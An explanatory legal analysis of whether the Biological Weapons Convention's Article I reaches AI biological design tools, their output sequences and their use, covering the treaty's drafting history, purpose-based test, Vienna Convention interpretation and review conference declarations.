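# Does the Biological Weapons Convention cover AI biological design tools?

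## The treaty, the AI tools and the question

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty in which states renounce biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, took effect on 26 March 1975, and was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited using biological weapons in war but not developing or stockpiling them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. De Vries, Burck and Veini (2025) recount in *The Biological Weapons Convention at Fifty* that negotiators in the 1960s separated biological weapons from the harder problem of chemical ones, and that the United States announced the end of its own biological programme in 1969. States agreed on the convention within three years of that announcement.

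The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, though some sources give 190. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which supports the treaty's meetings, lists 189 parties, four states that signed but never ratified (Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria) and four that did neither (Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel). The order of accession matches this count. *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists Comoros as the 188th party and Kiribati, which joined on 20 May 2025, as the 189th. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, gives 190, as does *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter summary from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI names the same two newcomers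 and no later one, so its extra party probably comes from a different starting count.

Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the BWC has no organisation to implement it and no inspectors (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The Unit, which is part of the UN, has four posts. It services meetings and collects the annual reports that parties agreed to exchange. A record 113 parties reported on their activities in 2024. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a verification protocol, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it. A Working Group of all parties, set up in 2022, is now considering verification again. Its tenth session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and it must report to a review conference due in 2027, according to Richard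 Guthrie's meeting reports for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

The treaty gives no agency or court the job of deciding whether the ban covers something new. For AI design tools, the answer has to come from the text and from how the parties interpret it, together or individually.

### The wording of Article I

The ban is in Article I, under which each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two categories of items, one in each part of the article.

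The first part, Article I(1), covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". It bans them when they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs, and the same culture can be lawful in a vaccine plant and unlawful in a weapons programme. This feature is usually called the general-purpose criterion.

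The second limb, Article I(2), covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for ...". "Such" refers to the agents and toxins in the first limb, so a sprayer falls under the second only if it is designed to use one of them.

Each prohibition here names an act and an object, so the question about AI has two parts. The first is whether a data file or a program is itself one of those objects. The second is whether a person who runs the program is already developing an agent, which is one of the prohibited acts, before any agent exists.

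The phrase about origin and method of production seems to fit AI well, but in English it may apply only to toxins. UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* paraphrases the article so that the phrase applies to agents as well. On that reading, it makes no difference whether an agent evolved naturally or was designed by a chemist or a computer model. The paraphrase also adds the "components" of agents and toxins, a word that comes from the parties' later agreements.

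Barry de Vries, a legal scholar at Giessen, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), where he credits the broad wording with ensuring that "all biological agents and technologies are covered", however science advances. That seems right for agents, but Article I does not use the word "technologies". Most of the difficulty is that a program that designs proteins is a technology but not obviously an agent, a toxin, a weapon or a means of delivery.

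### Design tools, chatbots and the way from file to molecule

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" for AI systems that learn from biological data and can help design "proteins or other biological agents". He uses "agents" in a loose scientific sense, which does not determine what the word means in the treaty.

Scientists write proteins and genes as strings of letters, one letter for each building block. A design tool learns patterns from very large collections of these strings. The user supplies a partial sequence, a three-dimensional shape or a function the product should perform, and the tool returns a new sequence, a predicted shape or a score. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. RFdiffusion does roughly the reverse, designing a new protein structure to meet a requirement such as binding to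 a given target. Evo 2 works on DNA. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters from all domains of life, and it can generate sequences on the scale of a million letters, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

In each case the output is a file. If the file records the order of letters in DNA, RNA or protein, diplomats call it digital sequence information, a term from biodiversity negotiations, not from the BWC. A design that exists only as a file is called an in silico design.

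The tool is also a file. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Nearly all of those countries must be parties to the BWC, since so few states are not. Of the 57 leading tools that the survey examined closely, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component.

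A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns mainly from text and answers in text. It can explain a laboratory method or help a student troubleshoot an experiment. Sandbrink argued that language models would make existing knowledge available to more people, whereas design tools would extend what skilled people could make. This distinction is still useful, but the two kinds of system now work together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that operate specialised biological tools for users who could not run them unaided. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, a general-purpose model, has autonomously designed protein binders that worked in laboratory tests. A legal test that depended on whether the user was working through a chatbot would therefore soon be outdated.

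In 2025, researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, based on a small, well-studied phage called ΦX174. Laboratory tests yielded 16 viable phages whose sequences differed substantially from known ones. Only two years earlier, Sandbrink had described design tools as limited to proteins with relatively simple, single functions. However, a later study cited by Chan and colleagues found that Evo 2's viable phages stay evolutionarily close to known sequences, and as of their September 2026 review, nobody had published an AI-designed human pathogen confirmed by experiment. The phage work has still changed the tone of discussions in Geneva, where the Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened its August 2026 meeting by pointing to recent reports of AI-designed viruses not previously seen in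 nature.

Turning a design file into a phage takes physical work. Somebody selects one design from many, and a commercial supplier or a benchtop machine synthesises the DNA. Chan and colleagues describe synthesis as the step at which a sequence becomes a molecule that a living system can propagate. The next step is growing and testing, where many designs fail; Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often do not function as intended. A weapons programme would also need production in quantity and some means of delivery. Chan and colleagues stress that generating a genome-scale sequence, constructing a viable organism and producing one with hazardous properties are distinct achievements. The distinction also matters legally, because the wording of Article I may fit one stage and not another.

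### The rule for reading treaties

The diplomats who drafted Article I did not have generative models in mind, so applying it to these tools requires interpretation. The general rule for interpreting treaties is Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work. An interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Vienna Convention entered into force in 1980 and does not formally govern older treaties, but the International Court of Justice treats Article 31 as customary law, which binds states anyway.

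Ordinary meaning comes first in the sentence, so the first question is whether a competent speaker would call a text file a "biological agent". The answer has to hold in more than one language, because the English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts are equally authentic, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* records. Comparing language versions can resolve an ambiguity. In August 2026 delegates were unsure whether a request for information "biannually", in the English documents of earlier review conferences, meant twice a year or every second year. CBW Events reports that they checked the other official languages, and all of them said every second year.

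Context means the rest of the treaty, including its preamble. Article X, which promotes peaceful cooperation, expressly mentions "scientific and technological information", but Article I does not. One can therefore argue that the drafters chose not to ban information.

The treaty's object and purpose suggest that it does cover designing a weapon on a computer. In the preamble, reprinted by the National Academies Press, the parties say they are determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents and toxins being used as weapons, and convinced that "no effort should be spared" to reduce the risk. It would be odd for a treaty with that aim to let a government perfect a weapon on a computer as long as it postponed the laboratory work. Good faith also weighs against reading the treaty that way.

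Article 31 does not rank these considerations, so an interpreter has to take them together. The usual view is that an interpreter can use a treaty's purpose to choose between possible meanings of its words, but not to add words that the drafters left out. Under the article, interpreters must also take account of later agreements between the parties on what the treaty means, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. This is why the conclusions of review conferences carry legal weight, and why individual governments' statements about AI can matter.

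### Three separate questions

Whether the BWC "covers AI" is too broad a question to answer. Suppose a government that is party to the treaty decides to make a toxin weapon. On Monday, its scientists download the weights of a protein model onto a government server. A university built the model for vaccine research and published it openly. By Wednesday, the scientists have used the model to generate the sequence of a new toxin and saved it in a folder. Some months later, they have a flask of the toxin in cold storage.

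The flask holds a toxin made with AI's help. The Convention prohibits it because it has no peaceful justification, regardless of how it was made. The Convention has no inspectors, but if it did and they found the flask, they would easily be able to show a violation.

If they had come on the Wednesday, they would have found only a design. The design cannot poison anyone, and calling it a toxin stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. But the scientists made it only for a hostile purpose, and it may contain much of the intellectual work behind the weapon.

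Whether the treaty prohibits the software is a separate question from whether it prohibits a particular use of it. On the Monday, the government had only the model. The numbers that make it up are the same as those on the university's server, where they help people design vaccines, so it is hard to see how one copy could be an item "designed to use" toxins for hostile purposes and the other not. But on the Tuesday the scientists ran the model to obtain a weapon, and that could amount to developing one even if neither the model nor the folder is a prohibited object.

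The second and third questions already worry people who don't want to make weapons. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study how far AI helps with weapons development may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties such as the BWC, and report that many test harmless stand-in tasks instead. Some of the studies they avoid would produce only text and sequences. Such studies could breach the treaty only if its ban can cover a design, or the use of a tool, before anyone has made an agent.

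## How a ban defined by purpose works

Nearly everything that a biological weapons programme needs also has a peaceful use. *Biological Agents*, a hazard profile on PreventionWeb, the UN's disaster-risk site, concludes that "no purely scientific definition of prohibited items is possible". Governments keep lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins for export licensing, but only as a guide. Article I instead defines the ban by purpose, so states don't have to amend the treaty when a new pathogen appears. Applying the ban does require deciding which purposes justify having a pathogen and whose purpose counts.

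### How the wording took shape

Britain tabled the first draft in Geneva on 10 July 1969, and CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reprints it. The draft covered microbial and other biological agents and separately banned "research aimed at production" of them, a clause that later drafts dropped. It did not mention toxins. In November 1969 an MP asked the government to add them, and the minister, George Thomson, replied that the draft dealt only with biological methods of warfare, as Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* records. But on 30 April 1970 the government told the Geneva conference that the draft should specifically cover toxins, according to Hansard's *Biological Weapons Toxins*. Sweden had proposed the addition that month. The United States tabled an amendment in June and Britain accepted it in July, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts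 U.S. Amendment*.

The Soviet Union and its allies had wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, but on 30 March 1971 they submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971) reproduces it. On 5 August, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts, available in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). Twelve countries sponsored the revised version of 28 September, which contains the wording of today's Article I.

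| Draft | Test for agents | Test for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| British, July 1969 | "no independent peaceful justification" | its purpose is "to facilitate the use" of agents for hostile ends |
| Soviet bloc, March 1971 | "not designed for" preventing disease or other peaceful purposes | "designed to facilitate the use" of agents or toxins for hostile purposes |
| US and Soviet, August 1971 | "no justification for prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | "designed to use" agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict |
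| Final, September 1971 | adds "protective" and the phrase about origin and method of production | unchanged |

The British drafts also banned the use of biological weapons, but the joint US-Soviet text did not. *CoW second reading starts and elements non-paper considered* (2022), a meeting report from the BioWeapons Prevention Project, gives two reasons. Some negotiators doubted that a disarmament treaty should deal with the laws of war, and some feared that a new ban on use would weaken the Geneva Protocol, then the only ban on using chemical weapons. Britain argued in August 1971 for restoring the ban on use, but did not succeed. Without that ban, much of the treaty's scope depends on how it defines the banned items, because every remaining verb in Article I takes one of those items as its object.

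### Agents, toxins and a comma

The treaty does not define "microbial or other biological agents". The British draft had come closer, referring to agents "causing death or disease by infection or infestation" in people, animals or crops. *Status of Toxins Under the BWC*, a memorandum in the US National Library of Medicine, infers from the historical context that biological agents are those that "proliferate in the course of doing harm". Proliferation is a sensible criterion because it separates anthrax bacteria, which multiply in a victim, from toxins, which do not. Harm is a less useful criterion because a harmless microbe is also a biological agent in the ordinary sense, and is lawful because it has peaceful uses. The AI-designed phages of 2025 are an example. They come within the words of the first limb, but they are legal because studying them is clearly a peaceful purpose.

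In 1970, NZPA-Reuter described toxins as poisonous chemicals "produced by biological organisms", such as tetanus toxin, puffer fish poison and bee venom. The library's memorandum reports no known definition of toxins in the treaty or its negotiating history, and suggests that they "were thrown in as an afterthought". They did come late, but the negotiators did not neglect them. The United Nations report lists a Swedish working paper of 6 July 1971 on the definition of toxins, and credits Sweden with the "broad definition of toxins" in the final article.

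That credit bears on whether the phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" describes agents as well as toxins. The comma after "agents" in the English text suggests that it describes only toxins. The August draft had neither the comma nor the phrase, and the September draft had both. The phrase is the only change between the two drafts that could be Sweden's broad definition of toxins. But the committee left the comma out when it summarised the article in its own report, and without the comma the phrase could just as easily describe agents too. A table in Pearson and Sims (2002), *The Resumed Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, shows that review conferences since the second have applied the phrase to both. The phrase probably began as a description of toxins alone, and the parties have since read it more broadly.

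The Swedish wording was needed mainly for toxins, because the term "biological agent" doesn't imply a natural origin. A virus assembled from synthetic DNA infects people just as its natural counterpart does, and most speakers would call both of them agents. But in 1970 the word "toxin" did imply that an organism had made the substance. Without the added phrase, a government could have argued that a chemist's exact copy of a snake venom was not a toxin.

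### Types, quantities and permitted purposes

The sensible reading of "of types and in quantities" is that a government needs a justification for holding that much of that particular agent. Read very literally, the "and" could mean that the ban applies only if the type and the quantity both lack a justification. A government could then keep a tonne of anthrax, because vaccine researchers need anthrax. That reading cannot be right, because the treaty is meant to exclude biological weapons completely.

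The permitted purposes are "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful". The word "other" implies that prophylactic and protective purposes must also be peaceful, so a government can't justify a stockpile meant to frighten an enemy by calling it protective. "Protective" was a late addition, suggested by the Netherlands and Italy. According to the United Nations report, the American and Soviet delegations both said that the word gave no basis for circumventing the convention. They said it made clear that states could develop "devices or methods" for protecting people against biological agents. That plainly covers masks, detectors and vaccines. It less clearly covers making a new agent in a laboratory to find out what protection people would need.

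Retaliation is not a permitted purpose either, so a state cannot keep plague in reserve in case somebody attacks it with plague. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, had the British phrase "never in any circumstances" added to the article, and the American, Soviet and British delegations all said that the convention would still apply in wartime.

### Whose purpose, and who judges it

The English text of Article I does not mention intent. It refers to types and quantities that have, or lack, a justification, which an outsider could in principle judge by comparing the contents of a freezer with a research plan. Specialists nevertheless often describe the test as one of intent. James Revill, who heads work on weapons of mass destruction at the UN's disarmament research institute, spoke to SIGNAL Media's *This Is the Law* of "the beauty of having a broad intent-based definition".

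The drafting history gives this objective reading some support. The Soviet-bloc draft of March 1971 relied on what the agents were "designed for", which depends on their maker, and the August text went back to the British term "justification". But the August text left out the word "independent", which the British had originally put before "justification" and which was the clearest sign of an outside standard.

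The other languages make the treaty harder to interpret. The Russian text bans types and quantities "not intended" for peaceful purposes, while the Spanish text, like the English, uses "justified". Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, if authentic texts differ and the ordinary methods of interpretation do not settle the matter, interpreters should adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts.

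A purely objective test and a test of intent can give opposite results. Suppose a military laboratory keeps one vial of a pathogen, no more than any vaccine laboratory would, and plans to grow it for a weapon. The vial passes the objective test, because a vial of that kind is easy to justify, but it fails the test of intent. An honest but disorganised scientist who has accumulated far more of the pathogen than the research could ever use would pass the test of intent but fail the objective one.

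The reading that best reconciles the texts is that the holder must have a genuine peaceful purpose and that the type and quantity must fit it. This reading makes both the vial and the hoard unlawful. It also suits the English wording, since a vial can only be justified by the activity it serves, and the military laboratory has no peaceful activity that would justify one. The practical drawback is that investigators could not establish a breach from an inventory of the freezer alone and would need evidence of what the laboratory was planning.

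The ban depends on the purpose of whoever makes or holds the agent. Article I binds states, so for a government laboratory the relevant purpose is the government's. For private laboratories, Article IV separately requires the state to prohibit and prevent the same activities. The purpose of an earlier owner or inventor does not carry over. For example, a weapons programme that obtains a strain from a culture collection cannot defend itself by citing the collection's good faith.

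The holder's purpose can also change. The August 1971 draft added the word "retain", which was not in the March draft. Because the ban covers retaining a stock as well as making it, a stock can be lawful when somebody makes it and become unlawful later, when the reason for keeping it has gone.

### The different test for equipment

The test in the second limb is what an item is "designed to use", with no reference to types, quantities or justification. An item's design depends on how and why somebody made it, so it does not change when the item changes hands. A crop sprayer that a weapons programme buys from a farmer is still designed for spraying crops unless someone modifies it, whereas a culture that the programme buys from a vaccine company becomes unlawful under the first limb.

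The general-purpose criterion in the strict sense therefore applies only to the first limb. Barry de Vries, writing for the Lieber Institute, applies it to both limbs when he describes a prohibition of "agents, equipment, and technology" that lack a peaceful justification. On that reading, every laptop and centrifuge in a weapons programme would be prohibited, because none would have a peaceful justification there. The text of Article I is narrower, and it became narrower during the negotiations. Until August 1971 the drafts covered equipment meant to "facilitate" the use of agents, but the final text covers only equipment designed "to use" them.

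The equipment test is in one respect stricter than the first limb's test, because it has no express exception for protective purposes. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a replica of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how dangerous the original was. American officials had disagreed about whether the treaty allowed this. A bomb of that type is designed to use biological agents in war, so building one seems to breach the treaty, but one can also argue that a replica built for study is not designed "for hostile purposes". Under the first limb's test, the argument would have been about whether the study was truly protective and whether it needed a working bomb.

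The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar structure and more careful wording. Under its Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Intent and amount are therefore separate tests, which the BWC combines in the word "justification". The BWC makes most sense if read as requiring both, although a later treaty on another subject can't settle what it means. The chemical treaty's list of permitted purposes is longer and includes law enforcement, which the BWC does not mention. Toxins fall under both treaties because they are also toxic chemicals, which the chemical treaty covers "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". This wording avoids the ambiguity created by a comma in the BWC.

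The Chemical Weapons Convention's equipment clause is narrower than the BWC's. It applies only to equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment" of chemical munitions. A reactor for making nerve agent would not qualify, but the treaty has separate rules for production facilities. The BWC has no such rules. Its drafters did mention production equipment in Article IX, which commits the parties to negotiate on chemical weapons and refers to equipment "specifically designed for the production or use" of chemical agents. Article I refers only to use, which makes it harder to argue that "equipment" there includes anything that helps to create an agent.

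### Three lawful stocks

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and doctors inject it to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. Both uses are peaceful, so the type of toxin is easy to justify, and whether the convention permits a given supply depends on the quantity. A medical dose weighs less than a millionth of a gram. A manufacturer with orders to fill can justify a bulk supply that a defence ministry without patients could not, even if the two supplies are chemically identical.

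Laboratories that test anthrax vaccines have more difficulty showing that their work is peaceful, because they need the dangerous form of the bacterium. Researchers vaccinate animals and then expose them to it, often through the air, since that is how a weapon would probably infect people. The purpose is protective and the stock is lawful, but the work can resemble weapons research. An outsider would want to know whether the number of animals justifies the amount of anthrax, and whether the tests require it to be prepared the way it was.

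The justification for keeping smallpox virus could run out. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the known remaining virus with its approval. Its member states have repeatedly put off destroying the stocks so that scientists can develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. No other peaceful reason for keeping the virus is very convincing. If that research ended, the stocks would lose their justification even though the virus itself had not changed, and their holders would have to destroy them or find another peaceful use for them. The Soviet Union prepared the same virus for use as a weapon after it had joined the treaty, a purpose nobody could have justified.

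### A toxin designed with AI

The same method applies to the earlier example of a government with a flask of AI-designed toxin. Designing such a toxin is realistic. The US National Academies judged in March 2025 that current or near-term AI tools could design biomolecules, including toxins, according to an article by the Cambridge researcher Lalitha Sundaram for the university's engineering biology centre.

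The protein in the flask has never existed in nature, but the BWC covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production." That clearly includes a poisonous protein made of the same building blocks as natural toxins. If the laboratory grew the protein in bacteria, it also fits the narrower sense of a toxin as a poison that living things produce. The phrase does not make every poison a toxin, and nerve gas, for example, is not one. A small synthetic molecule that a model proposed, and that resembles no natural substance, would be more doubtful under the BWC, but the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover it for states that have joined that treaty.

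The government wants the toxin for a weapon, so it has no justification for any quantity, and the first limb of the ban prohibits the flask.

A laboratory that made the same toxin to develop an antidote could argue that its purpose was protective, and the argument might succeed if the amount was small. It would still have more to explain than the anthrax laboratory, because anthrax already exists and nobody needs protection from a new toxin until somebody makes it. The laboratory would have to show that others were likely to design something similar, or that it could not develop the defence with a known toxin. The American and Soviet delegations' 1971 statements don't resolve this, since they concerned devices and methods of protection.

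Sundaram concludes that "the use or not of AI is immaterial" to whether the biological and chemical weapons conventions apply, because both are about purpose and not about specific agents or technologies. She is right about the flask, because under the first limb a toxin's lawfulness doesn't depend on how it was designed. AI could still matter as evidence, since a record of what the scientists told the model to aim for might be much better evidence of their purpose than the flask itself.

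Sundaram's reasoning is weaker where no biological material exists. Purpose separates lawful from unlawful items within the classes that Article I names, but it doesn't add new classes. For example, a general's map of the city he intends to infect serves an entirely hostile purpose, but it is not a biological agent. Sundaram writes that the BWC proscribes developing, producing or acquiring "a biological weapon", which assumes that a weapon, or at least the beginnings of one, exists.

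She cites a 2022 paper on the misuse of AI in drug discovery, in which a model predicted potential chemical weapons. Even if a weapons programme had run the same model, the purpose test alone could not establish that its output, a list of predictions rather than a stock of chemicals, was an item that either treaty prohibits.

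## What review conferences have agreed Article I covers

The words of Article I have not changed since 1971, but the parties have repeatedly agreed on statements about what the article means. Article XII provides for conferences to review how the treaty works and requires them to take account of new science and technology. Delegations go through the treaty article by article and try to adopt a final declaration by consensus, so any one of them can block it. Diplomats call the declaration's statements about what an article means "additional understandings". The treaty's support unit keeps an overview of these. According to VERTIC's *Background documents*, a reading list from a London non-profit that works on treaty verification, the overview is only a guide, and the authoritative wording is in the conferences' final documents.

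The statements settle some doubts about the wording of Article I, though not the hardest ones about AI.

### The statements of 1980 to 1996

In 1980 the first review conference agreed on only two short paragraphs about Article I, which appear in the University of Bradford's *Lecture No 8* (2024). In one, the parties noted the article's importance, and in the other they said they believed it "has proved sufficiently comprehensive to have covered recent scientific and technological developments". They did not name any specific science or make any commitment about future discoveries.

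The parties went much further in 1986. They expressed "apprehensions" about microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and about the possible use of advances in these fields for purposes contrary to the treaty. They agreed that the undertaking in Article I "applies to all such developments". In a separate paragraph, they confirmed that the Convention covers artificially created agents and toxins as well as natural ones. Later conferences kept both kinds of statement and revised them. *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, 2001), a report on a NATO workshop in Prague, gives the wording of the first four declarations.

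| Conference | Sciences named | Agents and toxins covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | none | no statement |
| 1986 | microbiology, genetic engineering, biotechnology | natural or "artificially created"; synthetic analogues of natural toxins |
| 1991 | the same three | "naturally or artificially created or altered" |
| 1996 | adds molecular biology and applications of genome studies | adds "as well as their components" |
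| 2006 | life sciences and "other fields of science relevant to the Convention" | "whether they affect" humans, animals or plants replaces "harmful to" |
| 2011 | unchanged | unchanged |

In 1986 the parties agreed that the ban covers toxins that are not proteins, and also their "synthetically produced analogues". So if a model proposes a small synthetic molecule that is a close chemical relative of a natural toxin, the ban covers it even if no organism makes it. A molecule that resembles no natural toxin is not an analogue of one, so its status under the BWC remains doubtful. The next two conferences neither repeated nor withdrew the sentence about analogues.

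The BWC Third Review Conference added the words "or altered" in 1991. These words certainly describe an anthrax strain with one changed gene, which is not obviously something a scientist has created. For AI-designed agents, it therefore makes no difference whether a laboratory has made something wholly new or a variant of a known agent. The parties also stated that the Convention covers "all" agents and toxins, without mentioning purpose in that sentence. Read literally, this would include harmless organisms such as brewer's yeast. In 1996 the parties corrected this by repeating the test of types and quantities.

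The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) also introduced the phrase "as well as their components". According to Pearson, the phrase was in Chile's proposed text but not in the American proposal. Chile also wanted to name "chemical components and products of living organisms", along with their analogues and modified derivatives, if they could have harmful effects on the body. The conference did not adopt that addition.

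A gene cut out of a virus, or one half of a two-part toxin, may be harmless alone but is plainly a component. The Prague workshop read the phrase as covering peptides and bioregulators, substances that control the body's functions. Pearson thought the 1996 wording clearly included prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. These are all physical substances, and it is much less certain whether a stored sequence could also be a component.

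### Why the list of sciences disappeared

Forty-nine people from 19 countries attended the Prague workshop in mid-2001 to prepare for the fifth review conference. The organisers asked each main speaker whether the 1996 wording still covered their field and, if not, what the parties should add. The many suggestions included proteome studies, neuroscience, biological control and bioinformatics (the use of computing to analyse biological data).

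Pearson pointed out that once a science is on such a list, the parties can hardly take it off, because removal might suggest that the science no longer matters. He saw more merit in the general term "life sciences". If the parties wanted examples, they could add a sentence confirming that "bioinformatics and databases and their applications are covered".

The fifth conference produced no agreed statement on Article I, so the parties went ten years without a new one. Talks on a verification protocol had just collapsed, and the parties suspended the conference in December 2001. On the last morning, the chair of the drafting committee released a text, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Draft Final Declaration* (2002), but it never became an official document. The parties reconvened in November 2002 and agreed on a modest programme of meetings.

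When the parties next agreed on a final document, at the Sixth Review Conference, they dropped the list of scientific fields. Guthrie (2007) explains in *A New Lease of Life* that they were concerned a list would not capture everything relevant. Under the BWC Sixth Review Conference's *Final Document* (2006), Article I covers any new scientific or technical advance, whether it comes from the life sciences or from "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". The parties also moved the phrase "naturally or artificially created or altered" so that it clearly describes both agents and toxins, since its old position had led to differing interpretations.

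The 2006 text also changed the phrase "harmful to" people, animals or plants, which earlier declarations had used to describe agents and toxins, to "whether they affect" them. Guthrie could not find a clear reason for this change. The newer wording more clearly covers a toxin that only sedates people, although the treaty itself never required harm.

The seventh conference met in December 2011 and repeated these paragraphs almost word for word. The eighth met in November 2016, and its final document "essentially echoed" the previous one, according to the Arms Control Association. The latest agreed statement on Article I is ten years old, and most of its substance is probably twenty years old. It predates AlphaFold's public debut in 2018, and the parties have never agreed on a reading of Article I with today's design tools in mind.

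### Whether "other fields of science" includes computer science

None of the declarations from 1980 to 2011 mentions computer science under Article I, but the 2006 phrase almost certainly includes it. The "other" fields in that phrase must lie outside the life sciences, and the only condition is that they are relevant to the Convention. Computer science easily meets that condition because it produces programs for designing toxins.

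The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) is better evidence. The parties set up a programme for reviewing science and technology related to the Convention, and for 2012 they chose a group of "enabling technologies" that includes "bioinformatics and computational tools" as well as machines for sequencing and synthesising DNA. They also mentioned this review in their 2011 statement on Article I, in the same sentence that refers to other fields. So although putting a subject on an agenda is not the same as agreeing that Article I applies to it, the two are hard to separate here.

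Participants in the Prague workshop had linked computing to weapons before 2011. They expected "in silico design from genomic sequences" to identify small molecules that interact with proteins, and they noted that some of these molecules could be misused as chemical or biological agents.

Saying that Article I "applies" to a science most naturally means that new methods create no exemption. An agent made in a new way is still an agent, and a government that uses a new method to develop a weapon is still developing one. It cannot mean that the ban covers everything the science produces. The parties have agreed since 1986 that Article I applies to genetic engineering, and nobody concludes that a gene-editing kit is a prohibited item. AI comes within Article I in the same way as genetic engineering, which leaves open whether a model or its output can itself be prohibited.

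The older wording gives some support to a wider reading. From 1986 to 1996, the parties referred expressly to the possible use of scientific developments for purposes contrary to the treaty, then agreed that Article I applied to "all such developments". One could argue from this that using a technique for hostile purposes is itself a breach. The parties left the reference out in 2006. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) show that India proposed restoring it, along with a call for regular reviews of science. The conference's final statement on Article I mentions the reviews but not the misuse.

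The parties were still concerned about misuse, since they put developments with "potential for uses contrary to the provisions of the Convention" on the agenda for those reviews. But the omission makes it hard to derive a ban on misusing software from the sentence on other fields of science by itself.

### The missing declaration of 2022

The ninth review conference met from 28 November to 16 December 2022, with 137 delegations. Its Committee of the Whole, which is open to every party, began reviewing the treaty article by article on 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the last of its 11 meetings, on 12 December, the committee had a compilation of all the proposals but no consensus on them. On 16 December the full conference considered a draft final declaration but did not reach consensus on it either.

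The delegates did agree on a shorter document that day. The final documents of 2006 and 2011 had three parts, covering the organisation of the conference, the declaration and the decisions. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) has no declaration. Its decisions set up the Working Group and asked it to recommend a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments and advising the parties about them, but none of them interprets Article I.

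The 2016 declaration still stands despite this failure. A declaration deals with the whole treaty, so a dispute over one article can block wording on another that everyone accepts, and the failure does not show that the parties disagree about Article I. The parties also did not withdraw what they had agreed before. They instructed the Working Group to take into account all documents agreed under the Convention, which include the earlier declarations. After a similar failure in 2001, the parties reaffirmed and extended the older statements in 2006, following a gap of ten years. The 2016 declaration will be eleven years old when the parties meet in 2027, unless they agree on something sooner.

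### The legal weight of the statements

Specialists often describe the commitments in a final declaration as politically binding. The declaration is not a treaty, and states do not ratify it. A draft resolution before the UN General Assembly (1991) appears to call that year's solemn declaration "political". The Prague workshop noted that review conferences do not change the Convention's prohibitions, and Pearson calls their results "shared extended understandings".

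A statement that creates no new obligation can still govern how to read an existing one, because Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of the parties' subsequent agreements and subsequent practice. According to a draft commentary by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, both require the parties to agree in substance on what the treaty means, so the parties must be aware of the interpretation and accept it.

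The Commission's 2018 conclusions specifically address conferences of parties. The legal effect of a conference's decision depends primarily on the treaty and the rules of procedure. A decision can embody a subsequent agreement to the extent that it expresses the parties' agreement in substance on how to interpret the treaty, whatever its form and even if it was adopted by consensus. However, consensus does not prove agreement in substance, because a delegation may accept a sentence it does not agree with to keep the rest of the text.

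Some sentences in the declarations meet this test much better than others. The agreement that artificially created agents and their components are "unequivocally covered by Article I" is a very clear interpretation by diplomatic standards. The parties' appeals in 1991 and 1996 for scientists to refuse weapons work are not interpretations. The sentence on other fields of science is an interpretation, but it is so general that it is hard to say what the parties agreed on in substance. A government could deny that this sentence covers AI-generated sequences without contradicting anything it had clearly accepted.

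Attendance is a further difficulty because an agreement between the parties must include all of them, and only 103 of the 155 parties took part in the 2006 conference. However, under the Commission's conclusions, silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. The parties have repeated the core wording over several decades, so it is hard for an absent state to argue that it never accepted that wording.

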